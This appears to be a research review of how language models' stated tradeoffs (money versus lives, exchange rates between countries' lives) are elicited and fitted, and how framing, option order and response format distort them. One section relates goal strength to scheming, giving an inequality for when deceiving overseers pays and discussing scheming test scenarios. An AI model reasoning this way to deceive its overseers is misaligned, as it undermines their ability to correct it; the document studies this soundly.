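# How framing, option order and response format change the tradeoffs measured in language models

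## What a tradeoff magnitude is and why researchers measure it

A tradeoff magnitude is how much of one thing a language model would give up for another, judging by its answers to questions about its preferences. It might be the amount of money the model would trade for one human life, or the number of lives in one country it would trade for one life in another. Researchers have begun to calculate these magnitudes, and some of the published figures look alarming. Critics reply that the figures change when the question is altered in ways that should not matter.

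Suppose a researcher offers a model two outcomes and tells it to reply with one letter. In option A, a person in Kenya who would otherwise have died recovers from an illness. In option B, the model receives $10,000 to use as it likes. This is a forced choice, a question that accepts only one of the listed options as an answer. One reply shows very little, so the researcher raises the sum step by step. The researcher also asks each version many times, because a model's replies vary from one sample to the next. With invented figures, the model might take the money in 1 of 20 replies at $10,000, 6 at $1 million, 10 at $5 million and 19 at $100 million. The indifference point, where the model is equally likely to choose either option, is then about $5 million, so the tradeoff magnitude is about $5 million per life.

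Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, ran this procedure with smaller stakes. They told six models, all since superseded, to act as assistant to a user who has just arrived for an appointment, and to accept or decline a refund in return for a delay. For a 60-minute delay, they tried 100 sums between €0.10 and €1,000 and fitted a curve to the yes and no answers to find the sum at which acceptance reached 50%. That sum was €0.20 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and €11.09 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 55 times as much. Sometimes no sum in the tested range is enough. Mixtral 8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral, refused every payment up to €1,000 for an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, so the experiment could establish only that its price was above €1,000.

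The curve is usually a logistic function. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at the price of a yearly tax. They wrote the probability of a yes vote at tax *t* as

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β*t*)))

where α sets the model's willingness to vote yes when the tax is zero and β sets how quickly a rising tax wears that willingness down. When *t* equals α/β the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so α/β is the indifference point. For one version of the policy, Claude Sonnet 5 came out at $1,155 a year. If β is close to zero, the tax hardly affects the vote and the fraction means nothing.

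An exchange rate is a tradeoff magnitude expressed as a ratio of quantities. If a model is indifferent between $5 million and one life in Kenya, and between $2.5 million and one life in Peru, its answers imply that it values one Kenyan life as much as two Peruvian lives, provided that value grows in proportion to the number of lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model to a large set of forced choices and reported in *Utility Engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They did not ask for that ratio in any single question.

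Every tradeoff magnitude comes from an elicitation, the whole procedure for getting a preference out of a model: the prompt, the options, the response format, the sampling of answers and the scoring. The elicitation also determines whose tradeoff the number describes. Cedro and colleagues cast the model as an assistant and Alexander and Kling cast it as an adviser, so their prices reflect a judgement about what suits somebody else. Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world the model itself would prefer. A model that would give up an hour of a user's time for €0.20 may be a bad assistant, but that price is weak evidence about what the model would give up for a goal of its own.

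All three studies collected stated choices, which are answers that have no consequences. A consequential choice is one that the model then has to carry out, or that changes what happens next in its environment. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then begin the one they had picked. For the longer professional tasks, the researchers cut replies off after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money, but the models could not have known this when they chose. A vivid story does not make a choice consequential. Wang and colleagues object to an earlier experiment that told a model it controlled a trolley heading for five people and counted its decision as revealed behaviour, because the trolley was hypothetical and a model could plausibly infer that.

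### Goal strength and claims about scheming

The magnitude of a tradeoff matters most for claims about scheming, in which a model deceives its overseers to protect a goal. A model that does this may have to do its assigned task worse, and its overseers may catch it and retrain it or shut it down. Someone who predicts that a model will scheme is therefore claiming both that it has a goal and that the goal is strong enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

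A simple inequality makes the point. Let *G* be the value to the model of protecting its goal, *c* the cost of deceiving whether or not it works, *L* the further loss if the overseers find out, and *p* the chance that they do not. Deception pays when

*pG* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*L*

With *p* = 0.8, *c* = 2 and *L* = 10, the right-hand side is 4, so *G* must be more than 5 for the model to deceive. Researchers who measure *G* at 8 would therefore predict deception, and those who measure it at 3 would predict honesty. Knowing only that *G* is above zero isn't enough to predict either. This reasoning is an inference from what the claim means, and it treats the model as if it weighed gains against losses. Someone who expects a model to deceive strategically to reach a goal already assumes something close to that. Researchers can test the prediction only if they can also measure what the model could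 lose by deceiving.

Many experiments on scheming set *G* instead of measuring it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which likens this research to earlier attempts to teach language to apes, objects that experimenters often give the model its goal in the prompt, sometimes with an instruction to achieve it "at all costs". That instruction sets the goal's strength, so any deception that follows may show how a model responds to forceful instructions but is poor evidence of how strongly it held the goal beforehand. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of test scenarios for models that act as agents, separates these cases. Scenarios with an explicit long-term goal or strategic hints test whether a model is capable of scheming, and scenarios with neither test its propensity to scheme. Only the propensity scenarios provide evidence about goals the model already has, and nobody has written down in advance how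 strong those goals are.

Tradeoff measurements look like a way to fill that gap, but one result suggests that they can depend heavily on context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of outcomes while varying the deployment context, the larger task the model is doing when it chooses. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. In a video blog script it did so for two regions, and in a news article, in a Reddit post and with no surrounding task it did so for none. A researcher who tested only one of these contexts could have reported that the model ranks preventing self-modification above preventing a death in most regions or in none, depending on the context chosen.

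### Repeatability, invariance and predictive value

A measurement can be sound in one respect and useless in another, so it helps to keep three properties apart.

A measurement is repeatable if the same question gets the same answer or, when a model answers at random between two near-equal options, the same share of replies for each option. Alexander and Kling drew ten independent votes at each tax level and put the standard error of a share near one half at about 0.15, which makes five yes votes hard to tell from six. More samples shrink that error at little expense, but they don't help if the model itself changes. The developers of the two newest models in that study offered them under undated names, so anyone who repeats the test next year could be questioning a changed model without knowing it.

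Invariance means that equivalent questions get the same answer. Two questions are equivalent if they describe the same outcomes and differ only in surface form, such as the order of the options, their labels, the phrasing or the currency. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices among priced options to estimate what they would pay for features such as a higher floor. The researchers ran the test first in Hong Kong dollars and then in US dollars, at a rate of 0.13 US dollars per Hong Kong dollar, and converted the second set of estimates back for comparison. The two sets should agree whatever the model's preferences. Repeatability does not guarantee invariance. A model that always picks the first option is perfectly repeatable, but its apparent preference reverses when the options are swapped.

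An answer has predictive value if it forecasts behaviour. A weaker version is that it forecasts other answers. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, fit values to 80% of a model's choices and check them against the remaining 20%. They argue that anyone can fit a utility function (a score for each outcome that reproduces the choices) to a fixed set of preferences, so the real test is whether the values carry over to new cases. A claim about scheming needs the stronger version, in which the answer forecasts what the model does when its choice has consequences. Economists who use surveys to value things without a market price, such as clean rivers, have long checked for similar properties, which they call reliability, convergent validity and criterion validity. Alexander and Kling applied that framework to language models but could not assess criterion validity because,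 in their words, "the model never pays".

Even if a model answers every equivalent question consistently, its answers may not predict its behavior. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass their tests by using a well-learned rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of household income. Conversely, tradeoffs measured within a news-writing task might predict the model's news writing quite well even if they don't hold in any other task.

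A model's answers should also usually change when the meaning of a question changes, for example when the amounts change. Ajayi and colleagues reason that if a model prefers A to B, it should, except in unusual circumstances, still prefer A when A has more of whatever makes it good. A model that always gives the same answer passes every test of invariance, but its answers give no information about value. In the first round of Alexander and Kling's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws, at taxes from $20 to $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000, so researchers can't estimate a price from those votes.

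Cedro and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, priced an hour's delay at €0.96 whether the user was waiting for a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser, although it seems reasonable for some of these delays to have a higher price than others. Translating the prompt into French raised the price to €6.14, and translating it into Chinese raised it to more than €1,000. The language of a prompt may hint at where the user lives and what an hour is worth there, but that doesn't justify a thousandfold difference.

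Surface changes are not always this easy to tell apart from changes in meaning. "One person survives" and "one person who would otherwise have died survives" look like two phrasings of the same outcome, but only the second rules out that the person was going to live anyway. Changes in deployment context are even harder to classify. One could argue that a life is worth the same in a Reddit post as in a news article, so the rate should not change. One could also argue that a model drafting a Reddit post is choosing what such a post would favour, which is a different question and deserves a different answer. Trhlik and colleagues do not try to separate a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects. A change in the rate counts against the measurement only to the extent that the two questions mean the same thing.

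### Three verdicts

The evidence could support a stable magnitude. Equivalent questions would then produce the same number to within sampling error, and a tradeoff of ten lives for one would be a property of the model, roughly as a boiling point is a property of a liquid. That number could be used directly in the inequality above.

The evidence could support a stable ranking without a stable magnitude. The model would then rank outcomes in the same order however the question was asked, but the measured distances between them would vary. A researcher could say that the model ranks a goal above a given sum of money, but not by how much. Such a ranking would show whether the model favors scheming in a given case only if a single ranked option combined the goal, the chance of discovery and the penalty. The evidence could also support neither a stable ranking nor a stable magnitude. If the order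 itself changes between equivalent questions, the apparent strength of a goal depends mostly on how the question is asked.

The results from Trhlik and colleagues seem at first to fit the middle verdict. Across their five contexts, rankings of 50 outcomes had an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Exchange rates were much less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, and for money against human life it was 1.89 times the smallest. If the measured value of a goal varied by a factor of 2.47, a *G* of 8 in one context could be 3.2 in another, which is below the threshold of 5.

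However, much of the high correlation comes from easy comparisons, such as saving a life against falling into debt. The order was less stable among outcomes ranked close together, and 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The conclusion may also differ between models. The median spread in exchange rates was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the five, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

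## How choices are turned into an exchange rate

Mazeika and colleagues reached their rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life in four steps. They collected choices between pairs of outcomes, fitted a utility to each outcome, fitted a curve to the utilities for different amounts of the same thing, and solved for the amounts at which two curves give equal utility. Each step adds an assumption, and these assumptions affect the rate much more than they affect the ranking of the outcomes.

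### Collecting the choices

The procedure starts with a list of 500 outcomes, each a short sentence. They range from minor ones, such as receiving a kayak or $10, to momentous ones, such as an asteroid impact that devastates Earth or a 10% fall in global poverty. Mazeika and colleagues showed a language model pairs of these outcomes as options A and B, introduced as "observations about the state of the world". They asked which implied state it would prefer and told it to reply with only the letter. They collected 20 replies for each pair, ten in each option order, because pooling both orders cancels a fixed bias toward one letter.

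The question does not specify that choosing one outcome prevents the other, so the word "trade" is the researchers' interpretation. In the conference version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompts set no shared baseline, so each model can assume its own. A model that assumed cancer had already been cured, for example, might assign little value to news of a cure. They report little distortion from this in practice but recommend further study.

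Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which would take about 2.5 million replies at 20 per pair. The researchers asked about 8,965 pairs, or 7%. They first compared each outcome with two others chosen at random and fitted provisional utilities. They then repeatedly added pairs that seemed close in utility and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons. Close pairs are more useful for measuring differences in utility. If a model prefers the fall in poverty to the kayak in all 20 replies, the replies don't show whether the gap between them is large or enormous.

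### Fitting a utility to each outcome

A language model doesn't always give the same reply, so the researchers needed a way to turn shares of replies into values. They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published the underlying idea in 1927. It treats the utility of outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μx and standard deviation σx, and the outcome with the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The chance that x beats y is therefore

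P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the function that gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. Suppose x has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and y has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The denominator is 1, the fraction is 0.5, and the language model should choose x about 69% of the time. The fitting program adjusts the mean and variance of every outcome, 1,000 numbers in all, until the predicted shares come as close as possible to the observed ones.

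The fit can also estimate the gap between two outcomes that the language model never compared directly. If x beats m in 80% of replies and m beats y in 80%, and each pair has a combined spread of 1, then each gap is 0.84 and the gap between x and y is 1.68. The predicted share of replies in which x beats y is 95%.

We can estimate how far apart a language model ranks two options only because its choices are inconsistent. If it always picked the same winner, its replies would establish only an order. Mazeika and colleagues note that a plain utility function is unique only up to monotonic transformations, so it can be stretched or squeezed in any way that preserves the order. When replies split 16 to 4, we can also estimate the size of the gap, but the estimate depends on the curve we assume. Under a bell curve, a 99% share implies a gap 2.8 times as wide as an 80% share does. Under the Bradley–Terry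 model, a common alternative that uses a logistic curve, the gap is 3.3 times as wide, although the order is the same.

### Origin and scale

Even with the curve settled, choices between pairs don't determine the zero point (the origin) or the unit (the scale), so the researcher has to set both by convention. Adding 5 to every mean leaves the differences between them unchanged, and therefore every predicted share. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation also leaves the shares unchanged, because the fraction inside Φ stays the same.

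Researchers set the zero point and scale of utilities in different ways. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeated the procedure on pools of 136 to 168 outcomes, shifted the utilities so that they averaged zero. An outcome with a utility of zero is therefore as good as the average outcome in its pool, and the zero point moves if the pool changes. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) set the standard deviation of every outcome's utility to 1, so a gap of 1 predicts that the higher-utility outcome will be chosen 76% of the time. *UtilityBench* (2026) used a Bradley–Terry fit to estimate the penalty for a wrong answer on each test question. It assigned the median question a penalty of 2, twice the reward for a right answer.

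*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a logistic choice model cannot separate the strength of a preference from the scale of the noise within a single two-option question. A language model with weak preferences and little noise would give the same replies as one with strong preferences and a lot of noise. A ratio of two weights from the same fit avoids this problem, because the unknown scale multiplies both weights and cancels. In that paper the ratio is a penalty on risk, and exchange rates rely on the same cancellation.

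### What the held-out test checks

Researchers test the fit by predicting choices that they left out of it. For randomly selected held-out pairs, Mazeika and colleagues compared the option each model was predicted to choose more often with the one it actually chose more often. The two matched in 92.0% of cases for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random. The researchers also found cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models.

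*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the procedure to a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and found similar results. It used 144 teaching scenarios and asked about all 10,296 pairs ten times each. The fitted utilities picked the observed winner 92.79% of the time, and 99.78% of sampled triples were free of cycles. Many of these comparisons were probably easy, because each teaching principle appeared in one scenario that followed it, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it.

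These results are good evidence for a ranking and against the claim that the replies are noise, but they are much weaker evidence of how far apart the options are. After rounding, a predicted share of 51% and an observed share of 99% count as a match, although they imply very different gaps. Many random pairs are also lopsided, and a roughly correct order is enough to predict those.

### Solving for the exchange rate

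To get exchange rates, the researchers use outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as N lives saved in a given country, and fit a utility to each amount as before. For each good X they then fit the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where b is the utility of a single unit and a, the slope, sets how quickly utility rises with the amount. Every tenfold increase adds the same utility, 2.3 times a, so going from 1 life to 10 counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Mazeika and colleagues report that the curve often fits very well, and they dropped any good whose mean squared error was above 0.05.

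For goods X and Y with the same slope, setting a ln Nx + bx equal to a ln Ny + by gives an exchange rate of

Nx / Ny = exp((by − bx) / a)

The exchange rate doesn't depend on the origin or unit of the utility scale. Adding a constant to every utility leaves by − bx unchanged, and changing the unit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a rate of ten to one corresponds to a gap in b of 1.15. This gap is moderate, since the fitted utilities in the study ran from about −3 to 3.

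If the slopes differ, no single exchange rate exists. For example, if X has a slope of 0.5, Y has a slope of 0.4, and one unit of each has the same utility, then 1,000 units of Y are worth only about 251 units of X. Mazeika and colleagues combine what they call forward and backward comparisons into one reciprocal rate, so that if one unit of Y is worth ten of X, one unit of X is worth a tenth of Y. They then express all the rates relative to one reference good. When they compare lives in different countries, the reference is lives in Japan.

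Among the eleven countries plotted for GPT-4o, the model's answers placed the highest value on lives in Nigeria and the lowest on lives in the United States, with Pakistan above China. A similar experiment on religion gave a rate of about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Another experiment measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by health. GPT-4o's answers placed a higher value on its own wellbeing than on that of a middle-class American, and a higher value on the wellbeing of other AI systems than on that of some named people.

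The axis for the wellbeing results runs from 0.00001 to 1,000. Ordinary utility gaps can easily produce rates this extreme because the formula is exponential. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a utility gap of 5 gives a rate of about 22,000 to one. Such a rate probably comes from extending the curve well beyond the amounts in the questions, so it deserves less trust than a rate of two or three to one.

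The same paper includes a simpler measurement that relies on fewer assumptions, since it needs neither fitted utilities nor a logarithmic curve. Mazeika and colleagues gave models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices and read off the indifference point, as in the studies of refunds and river taxes.

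### Three numbers that researchers call exchange rates

In this report, "exchange rate" means a quantity ratio like the one Mazeika and colleagues calculate. Other researchers use the term for different measures, which can give very different values for the same language model.

In an invented example, a model's utility is 0 for "no change", 0.5 ln N + 2 for N lives saved in country X, and 0.5 ln N + 1 for N lives saved in country Y. One life saved in X has a utility of 2. Saving N lives in Y has the same utility when 0.5 ln N = 1, so N is e², or about 7.4. The quantity ratio is about 7.4 lives in Y for one in X.

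Another method is to divide the utility of one life in X by the utility of one life in Y, which might give 2. Trhlik and colleagues calculated their exchange rates this way. They set "no change" to zero, then took the absolute value of one fitted mean divided by another. The ratio is how many times as far from "no change" one outcome is as the other. It equals the number of lives in Y that would balance one life in X only if every extra life adds the same utility, which is not true on a logarithmic curve.

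A ratio of utilities also depends on where the researcher puts zero. If zero were the average outcome, and that average was 0.8 on the old scale, the two utilities would fall from 2 and 1 to 1.2 and 0.2, and their ratio would rise from 2 to 6. The quantity ratio would still be 7.4. "No change" is a much more meaningful zero than the average of an arbitrary pool, but it is still the researcher's choice, and the fitted position of every other outcome relative to it contains some error. *UtilityBench* avoids the dependence on zero by taking the exponential of the difference in utilities, which would give 2.7 here, but this assumes that equal differences mean equal cost ratios.

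The researcher could also ask the model directly how many lives in Y it would give up for one in X. The invented model might reply "one". Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o, if asked outright, may deny preferring one country's population to another's, even though its choices imply a strong preference. A direct answer involves no fitted utility or curve, so there is no origin or scale to settle, but it doesn't measure the tradeoff implied by the model's choices.

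In this example the three numbers are 7.4, 2 and 1, although the model's preferences are the same in all three cases. Names can add to the confusion. The willingness to pay in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* is a quantity ratio inferred from choices, the price that would offset a feature, though it sounds like an amount that the model states.

### Why magnitudes are more fragile than rankings

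A small change in fitted utility can multiply an exchange rate without changing the order of any outcomes. Suppose that saving N lives has a utility of 0.5 ln N + 1.6 in country P and 0.5 ln N + 0.9 in country Q, and that rewording the question raises the curve for Q by 0.3, which is 5% of the utility range from −3 to 3. The number of lives in Q valued the same as one life in P then falls from about 4.1 to about 2.2.

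| Outcome | Utility with the first wording | Utility with the second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lives in P | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 100 lives in Q | 3.20 | 3.50 |
| 10 lives in P | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 10 lives in Q | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| 1 life in P | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 1 life in Q | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Lives in Q worth one life in P | 4.1 | 2.2 |

The ranking of the six outcomes is the same under both wordings, but the exchange rate falls by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8. The change would be easy to miss in the replies because, with a combined spread of 1, the model chooses one life in P over one life in Q in 66% of replies instead of 76%, a difference of about two replies in 20.

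Random error of this size in a single pair would matter little, because each outcome in the original study appeared in about 36 pairs and the fit averages over them. But a change of wording could shift the replies in all of those pairs in the same direction, and collecting more samples would only make the estimate of the shifted value more precise.

A shift of size d multiplies the exchange rate by e^(d/a), so the same shift changes the rate more when the slope a is smaller. A shift of 0.3 multiplies the rate by 1.35 at a slope of 1 and by 3.3 at a slope of 0.25. Exchange rates are therefore least reliable for goods whose amount hardly affects the model's choices. At a slope of zero, the model is indifferent between 1 life and 1,000, and the formula divides by zero.

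Shifts can also change rankings. A shift of 0.3 can reverse the order of any two outcomes that were less than 0.3 apart, and a long list contains many such pairs. But every shift changes an exchange rate, including shifts too small to reverse the order of two outcomes.

A ratio of utilities has a different weakness, which is that small errors can change it greatly when the denominator is close to the anchor. If one outcome has a utility of 2 and another has a utility of 1, an error of 0.1 in either direction in the smaller utility puts the ratio between 1.8 and 2.2. If the smaller utility is 0.15, the same error puts the ratio between 8 and 40. If it is 0.05, the error can take it to −0.05, so an outcome that was slightly better than no change becomes slightly worse. The ratio then goes from 40 to −40, and a researcher who takes absolute values, as Trhlik and colleagues do, would report 40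 both times and miss the reversal.

This may explain part of the spread in their results. Across deployment contexts, the median factor was 2.47, but the 95th percentile was 38 overall and 155 for Mistral Small 4. Denominators near "no change" would produce a long tail like this even if the contexts shifted every utility only slightly. The median is therefore a better guide than the tail to how much the contexts matter.

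### The original robustness checks

Mazeika and colleagues ran five sets of checks on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to see whether their utilities depend on the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages. They altered capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They reworded the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?". They replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also placed the question after long logs of unrelated programming work. They call the rewording a framing test, but it did not change how the outcomes were described, so it does not test the effect of describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

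Each check compared the whole list of fitted utilities under one version with the list under another, using the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the paired values follow a straight line. The correlations were high throughout, and far above those for randomly generated utilities. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's replies are, also had little effect, with correlations above 0.99. These results make it unlikely that the replies are arbitrary.

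However, exchange rates can be unstable even when the correlation is high. Suppose that utilities are spread evenly from −3 to 3, and that a rewording moves the whole curve for each good up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between the old and new utilities would still be about 0.985, but at a slope of 0.5, a typical exchange rate between two goods would change by a factor of 2.3. For comparison, when a language model in the paper played the parts of politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98. The two are political allies, but few people would assume that they have identical priorities.

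In one check, the researchers did track individual utilities, following seven outcomes for GPT-4o mini as they revealed more of a programming log over ten checkpoints. They describe the drift as minimal, with trend lines sloping between −0.06 and 0.07. If those slopes are per checkpoint, the utility that changed fastest rose by about 0.6 over the whole log. That is small compared with a range of 6, but a shift of that size in one good's utility curve would multiply its exchange rates by more than 3 if the curve had a slope of 0.5.

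The best support for the magnitudes comes from an experiment with gambles. If the distances between utilities are meaningful, a gamble with a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. A utility function that captured only the order of preferences need not satisfy this. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to both gambles and guaranteed outcomes and found that the average error shrank as models became more capable. The plotted errors range from roughly 0.3 to 1.0, so even the best models did not match the prediction closely. If those errors are in the same units as the other utilities, the smallest is about the size of the shift that changed the exchange rate between P and Q by a factor of 1.8.

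## Whether choices respond consistently to amounts

A model has an indifference point only if its choices respond consistently to the amount offered. When an option improves and nothing else changes, the model should choose it at least as often as before, a property economists call monotonicity. Monotonicity constrains only the order of the choice shares, so, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out, a model can sometimes pick the worse of two options without violating it, as long as it picks the better one more often.

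A choice curve plots the share of replies that accept an amount against the size of that amount, to show whether choices respond consistently as the amount changes. In the invented example below, three models choose between saving one life and receiving a sum of money, and each figure is the share of replies that take the money.

| Sum offered | Steady model | Flat model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|---|
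| $1 million | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| $2 million | 20% | 85% | 60% |
| $5 million | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| $10 million | 75% | 85% | 35% |
| $20 million | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| $50 million | 100% | 85% | 95% |

The steady model's curve crosses 50% once, at $5 million, so that is its price for a life. The flat model's curve never crosses 50%, and the share does not appear to fall as the sum shrinks, so the model may have no price, even below $1 million. The uneven model's curve crosses 50% three times, at about $1.8 million, $3.5 million and $14 million, and its answers give no reason to choose one of these prices over the others. A researcher who fits a logistic curve to its replies will still get a single price, because a logistic curve either always rises or always falls.

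### Curves that give no single price

Both failures occur in real data. In the river-tax study, Alexander and Kling found that GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time when the tax was $3,000 a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to the tax when the cleaner rivers were far from the household, but voted yes at almost any tax when the rivers were nearby. The newest models' curves sloped clearly downward, reaching 0% yes votes for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at the highest tax. Every prompt listed No before Yes, so a habit of answering yes, or of picking the last option, could have produced the flat curves.

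In the refund study, Cedro and colleagues found that most models switched sharply from refusing to accepting as the refund rose, but some suddenly refused sums of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000. Every model also undervalued or turned down money in at least one scenario when the inconvenience was zero, such as €1,000 for waiting 0 minutes. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. If that was why they refused, the amount affected how trustworthy the offer seemed as well as its value, and refusing could be reasonable. The refusals still distort the estimated price, because the fitted curve assumes that acceptance only rises as the refund increases.

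Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, tested eight models on penalties and rewards meant to matter to an AI. In each game, the model picked 1, 2 or 3, scored that many points and aimed for the highest score. In five scenarios, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as deletion or a loss of computing capacity, with a severity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, picking 2 brought free time. The researchers collected 50 replies at each severity. Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, 23 showed a statistically significant response to severity, and the researchers counted only 15 with a switching point inside the tested range. GPT-5's fitted switching point for losing computing capacity was 16.4, above the scale's maximum of 10.

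They classed 45.8% of the 48 curves as unstable. One reversal is enough for a curve to be classed this way, so the label covers very different behaviour, including strong responses to the amount. One example is GPT-4o's response to deletion, in which the share of replies picking 3 ranged from 0% to 100%.

Researchers can guard against this by checking the curve before they report an estimate. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, which offered models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble. In one version, the tokens determined how strongly another AI's replies would be steered towards helpfulness. The choices of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, shifted by 4.12 tokens, the largest raw shift in that experiment. The researchers withheld this estimate because the curve failed their monotonicity check and so had no valid indifference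 point.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues tested monotonicity on a much larger scale, using outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list. They turned each outcome into a seven-step ladder, with the original statement at step 4, three less desirable versions below it and three more desirable ones above it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the new versions, changing one property each time. One example in its instructions was a generator that goes from poor quality to excellent. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision.

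OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then audited 146 ladders with three tests:

- It chose between every pair of steps, in both orders, and a ladder passed if GPT-5.5 picked the intended step at least 95% of the time. 123 passed.
- It ranked all seven steps in shuffled order, and a ladder passed only if the ranking matched exactly. 109 passed.
- It judged whether each step up changed only the intended property. Nine ladders clearly passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones.

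A hundred ladders passed all three tests. The researchers compared each of a ladder's seven steps with 30 fixed comparison statements, running 20 trials per pair, half in each option order. Each combination of ladder and comparison statement gave one seven-point choice curve, or 3,000 curves per model. They tested 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two.

Their main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall, even slightly, from one step to the next. It averaged 59.5% across the 16 configurations and ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%. The lowest score was for GLM-4.5 Base, a Zhipu AI model that had not been trained to act as an assistant. Without it, the average is 62.8%.

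The curves score much better on two other measures. Isotonic regression finds the closest curve that moves in only one direction, and its R², the share of the original curve's variation that this closest curve reproduces, averaged 0.932. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test found an ordered trend across the steps in 77.2% of curves. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to how good an outcome is, but not consistently enough to have coherent values.

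### Model size and reasoning

Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Ajayi and colleagues did not find that coherence grows with scale. With or without reasoning, the middle-sized GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the full GPT-5.4. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

| Model | Never dips, reasoning off | Never dips, reasoning on | Trend detected, reasoning off | Trend detected, reasoning on |
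|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid (Zhipu AI) | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The researchers conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent than its teacher, but three model sizes from one developer are too few to test that. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested forecasts rather than tradeoffs, and there too the larger model did little better. It measured whether models' probability estimates move in the right direction as the dose in a question changes. Claude Opus 4.6 got the direction wrong in 29.2% of cases and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 29.3%.

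Reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family, by 4 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and by 2 in Nemotron, but lowered it by 9 points in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. In all six models, it also reduced the share of curves with a detectable trend. A flat curve passes the strict test because it never dips, so some of the gain may come from models reasoning to the same answer at every step.

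Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a model scoring high partly because its choices against the comparison statements often didn't depend on the step at all. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves never dipped but only 58.0% had a detectable trend, so at least 22% never dipped without having a detectable trend.

The effect of reasoning also varied by subject. For GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the pass rate from 56% to 90% on ladders about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning brings out values a model already has rather than creating new ones. However, the religion score comes from a single ladder, and the life and species score from four.

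### How much noise, ties and the ladders explain

Strict monotonicity is a severe test because a single dip fails a curve. In the average configuration, 40.5% of curves had at least one dip, but each curve has six steps up, so as few as one step in 15 may have gone the wrong way. Random answers would produce dips in far more curves. If a model's answers at each of the seven amounts were either all for the ladder statement or all against it, at random, only 8 of the 128 possible curves (about 6%) would never dip.

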